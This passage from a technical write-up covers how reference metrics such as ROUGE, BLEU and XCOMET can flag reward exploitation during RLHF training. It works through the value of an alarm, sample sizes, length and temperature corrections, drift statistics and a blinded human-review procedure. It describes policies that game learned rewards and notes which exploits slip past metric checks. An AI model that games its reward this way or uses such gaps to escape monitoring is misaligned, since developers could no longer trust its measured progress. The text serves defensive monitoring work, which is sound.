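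Checkpoints of one policy should differ less than rival systems do, and the same data allow a small test of this. Two entries used the same translation model, NLLB, but chose their output by different methods. XCOMET's errors on the two differed by 0.36 for Chinese–English, 0.20 for Hebrew–English and 0.65 for English–German, while its errors across all systems spanned 2.82, 1.51 and 2.83 for the same pairs. So $b$ seems steadier among variants of one model. But the two variants were also close in quality, and XCOMET still ranked them in the wrong order in two of the three language pairs.

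### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 10% of a developer's runs exploit the reward and the rest really improve. Suppose also that the reference metric falls in 70% of the exploiting runs and 50% of the improving ones. The probability of exploitation after an alarm is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.5} = \frac{0.07}{0.52} \approx 13\%$$

The alarm has barely changed the developer's estimate. If the metric fell in only 10% of improving runs, the same alarm would raise the probability of exploitation to $0.07/0.16 \approx 44\%$. That easily justifies paying people to read some outputs, but it isn't enough to abandon a run.

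These rates are illustrative, but a false-alarm rate of 50% is realistic. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, ROUGE-1 fell for two of the four policies that people rated above the starting model. Making false alarms rarer would help much more than making the metric more sensitive. If the metric fell in every exploiting run but also in half of the improving runs, the chance of exploitation after an alarm would still be only 18%.

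For single outputs, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, provide real frequencies. Crowd workers judged 1,455 answers that several systems gave to questions from the MS MARCO dataset:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **ROUGE-L above 0.5** | 285 | 19 |
| **ROUGE-L below 0.5** | 815 | 336 |

Of the answers with high ROUGE-L scores, 94% were correct, compared with 71% of those with low scores and 76% of all answers. A high score was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a low score was very weak evidence that it was wrong. Some of the exceptions came from errors in the references. One reference wrongly gave 37 to 41 weeks as the age at which a fetus can be felt moving, and two systems that repeated this got perfect scores.

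Nobody had optimized these systems against a learned reward, so the proportions could be quite different for an exploiting policy. The asymmetry will probably remain wherever a question has many good answers and the metric uses only one of them as its reference.

### How many prompts a monitor needs

Some small falls are just noise from the choice of prompts. Suppose a developer scores two checkpoints on the same $n$ prompts, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation $s$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

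$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a drop of 0.01 in ROUGE when the standard deviation is 0.12 takes $7.85 \times 144 \approx 1{,}130$ prompts. A drop half as large takes four times as many, about 4,500, and a drop of 0.05 takes about 45.

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) used simulations based on English–German translation models to estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. By that standard, the falls that Shu and colleagues saw, 1.1 points on 2,000 Russian–English sentences and 1.3 points on 3,003 German–English sentences, are probably real but not much larger than the noise.

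Testing many checkpoints during monitoring raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changed and the tests were independent, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" change 64% of the time. A stricter threshold would make false alarms less likely, as would waiting for a second checkpoint to confirm the fall.

More prompts reduce noise but do nothing about $b$, so a change of style can still lower ROUGE in a sample of any size.

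The human ratings used to decide whether an alarm was false have the same problem. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from a 2019 conference and found that the most common design had three workers rate each of 100 outputs. With typical variation among workers and outputs, this design can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also warn that small studies that do find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size.

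Roit and colleagues used the same number of raters and summaries but asked yes-or-no questions. Their weak-penalty policy gained 29 points for support and 26 for conciseness, both well above 20 points (0.2), but only 16 for capturing the main idea. The conclusion that its fall in ROUGE was a false alarm seems safe for the first two qualities but less so for the third.

### What makes an alarm more informative

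Anything that keeps $a$ positive or $b$ constant makes a fall in the metric better evidence of a fall in quality.

For $a$, the references need to be better than the policy's outputs. BLEU agreed with chatbot users much more often when Chang and colleagues took the references from strong language models. A developer can check the references by having people compare them with the outputs without knowing which is which. If people prefer the outputs half the time or more, the metric has probably stopped being useful for that task. But better references aren't sufficient. Freitag and colleagues used professional translations as references, which were presumably far better than any of the systems' outputs, and BLEU still gave a false alarm.

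Length and sampling temperature affect $b$ and are easy to control. Every checkpoint should generate its outputs at the same temperature, preferably the one that users will get, because Stiennon and colleagues found that changing the temperature could reverse which policy had the higher ROUGE score. They also corrected human preferences for length. They fitted a model that predicts the preferred summary from the identities of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths, then set that logarithm to zero. The same approach works for a reference metric:

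$$M_i = \mu_{\text{policy}} + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_{\text{ref},i}} + \text{error}$$

The developer then compares the two values of $\mu$. A straight line is a crude fit, since overlap often peaks near the length of the reference. The reward model may also overrate longer answers, in which case correcting for length removes evidence of exploitation. It is safer to report the metric with and without the correction, along with the average length.

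A sudden fall is somewhat more suspicious than a slow one because style tends to shift gradually, so adjacent checkpoints should have nearly the same $b$. But an ordinary bug can also cause a sudden fall, and exploitation can cause a gradual one, as it did with the formatting flaw that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on training legal reasoning models, proposes two statistics for following such changes. The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between learned reward and true reward over a sliding window of recent outputs. It should be close to 1 in a healthy run and drift toward 0 or below when the policy exploits its reward. With a reference metric in place of the true reward, the correlation has the advantage that a slow, uniform change in $b$ hardly affects it within a short window. However, it would start well below 1, and it could fall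 even in a healthy run if the outputs became more alike in quality.

The second statistic, the regret gap, compares gains since the start of training:

$$\text{RG}_t = (R_t - R_0) - \alpha\,(Q_t - Q_0)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how the learned reward moved with true reward in the first tenth of the run. If a developer uses $M$ instead of $Q$, and the policy improves early while ROUGE falls, $\alpha$ will be negative. The gap then stays near zero as long as that pattern continues. This would prevent false alarms from steady drift, but it would also treat any exploitation that began during the first tenth as normal.

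Agreement between metrics can be strong evidence of exploitation if their errors are independent. In the example with a 10% prior and a 10% false-alarm rate, a drop in a second metric with the same rates and independent errors would raise the probability of exploitation from 44% to 84%. If the second metric falls whenever the first one does, the probability stays at 44%. ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr all drop when a policy rewords its outputs, so a drop in all three is little more evidence than a drop in one. A better set would combine one of them with a check that rewording hardly affects, such as a test of whether the source supports each claim.

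A clear case comes from speech synthesis. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) used one quality score at a time as the reward. Training on SCOREQ raised that score almost to its maximum, but every independent judge's score fell sharply and the audio degenerated into padding. The score from one judge, UTMOS-v1, fell from 4.51 to 1.23 even with a KL penalty. Human listeners also rated the result far below the starting model. Training on Distill-MOS or DNSMOS did no such harm, and UTMOS-v1 did not fall. UTMOS-v1 therefore matched the outcome both times, but the SCOREQ failure was so severe that most checks would have caught it.

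Averages can also hide exploitation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing two reward models' average scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training most, so it compares the full score distributions on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. A simpler option with a reference metric is to look at individual prompts, starting with those where the learned reward rose most.

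### Using the metric to choose what people read

Even a fairly poor metric can help a developer decide which outputs are worth reading. Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations chosen because BLEURT and BLEU disagreed strongly on them, and found that five had got worse. But they didn't examine a comparison group, so it isn't clear whether the disagreement helped them find bad translations. Five in 40 randomly chosen translations might also have got worse.

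A procedure that fixes this could work as follows:

1. Before training, set aside prompts and references, fix the sampling settings, and decide how large a fall in the metric will start a review.
2. When the metric falls by that much while the reward rises, generate outputs for the same prompts from the current checkpoint and the last one that people approved.
3. Choose one group of prompts at random. Choose a second group, the flagged prompts, where the reward rose most and the metric fell most.
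4. Mix the two groups and show reviewers each pair of outputs in random order. They should see the prompt and any source text, but not the scores or the reference.
5. Ask which output is better overall, and separately about accuracy, missing content and padding.
6. Compare the results for the two groups.

Blinding reviewers takes care, because checkpoints develop recognizable phrasing. Before their annotators compared two policies, Chang and colleagues removed openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!" that would have revealed which policy wrote each answer. Hiding the reference also matters, because reviewers who judge answers by their resemblance to it will repeat the metric's mistakes.

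The number of pairs to review depends on the smallest difference that matters. In simulations by Card and colleagues, when 65% of people preferred one system, a sample of 100 people detected the preference more than 80% of the time, while a sample of 25 detected it only about 30% of the time. For a preference of 55%, the usual formula gives a required sample of about 780. A review of 100 pairs can therefore catch a serious decline but not a slight one.

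Only the random group gives a fair estimate of overall quality. Chaganty and colleagues show how to combine such a sample with the metric's scores for all outputs, which cost almost nothing. With $y_i$ for the human rating of output $i$ and $g_i$ for its metric score, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \alpha\, g_i\big)$$

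where $\alpha$ is the covariance between ratings and metric scores. If the sample happens to contain outputs with unusually high metric scores, the second term corrects for it. The estimate stays essentially unbiased even when the metric is bad, because a useless metric gets an $\alpha$ near zero.

However, Chaganty and colleagues needed only 7% to 13% fewer ratings, and even a perfect metric would have cut the number by no more than about two thirds, because the raters themselves were inconsistent. Asking better questions helped more. When workers corrected a summary instead of rating it, and the amount of editing was used as the score, the variance between workers was about a third as large.

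In the review itself, each combination of results points to a different explanation:

| Random prompts | Flagged prompts | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output better | Better or about equal | False alarm, probably from a change in wording | Continue, and measure later falls from this checkpoint |
| New output worse | Worse | Exploitation | Return to the earlier checkpoint and add the reviewed pairs to the reward model's training data |
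| Better or about equal | Worse | Exploitation on certain kinds of prompts | Find what the bad outputs have in common and correct the reward for it |
| Worse | Better or about equal | Exploitation that the metric doesn't locate | Return to the earlier checkpoint and look for a trait that barely affects overlap |
| No clear preference | No clear preference | Too few pairs, or a higher reward without better outputs | Review more pairs, and stop training if a useful gain looks unlikely |

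Before concluding that a policy exploited its reward, the developer should check that the reward model scored the worse outputs higher. If it scored them lower, the policy got worse on those prompts for some other reason, perhaps as a side effect of gains elsewhere. Asking about each quality separately matters when qualities move in opposite directions. For example, the policy from Song and colleagues produced more complete but less faithful outputs, and an overall preference would have hidden the loss of faithfulness.

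A held-out AI judge can do much of the reading at lower cost, but it may share the reward model's weaknesses. If it does, it will tend to give high ratings to outputs that exploit them, as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. People should therefore still read some of the pairs when the judge rates the new outputs higher. If it rates the old outputs higher despite this bias, that is strong evidence of a decline.

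Developers also need to review a few random outputs at regular intervals, even when the metric hasn't fallen, because reviewing only after a drop will miss exploitation that doesn't lower the metric. For example, a policy that ended every summary with a needless "What should I do?" might keep nearly the same ROUGE score, but a reader would notice the habit within a few summaries.
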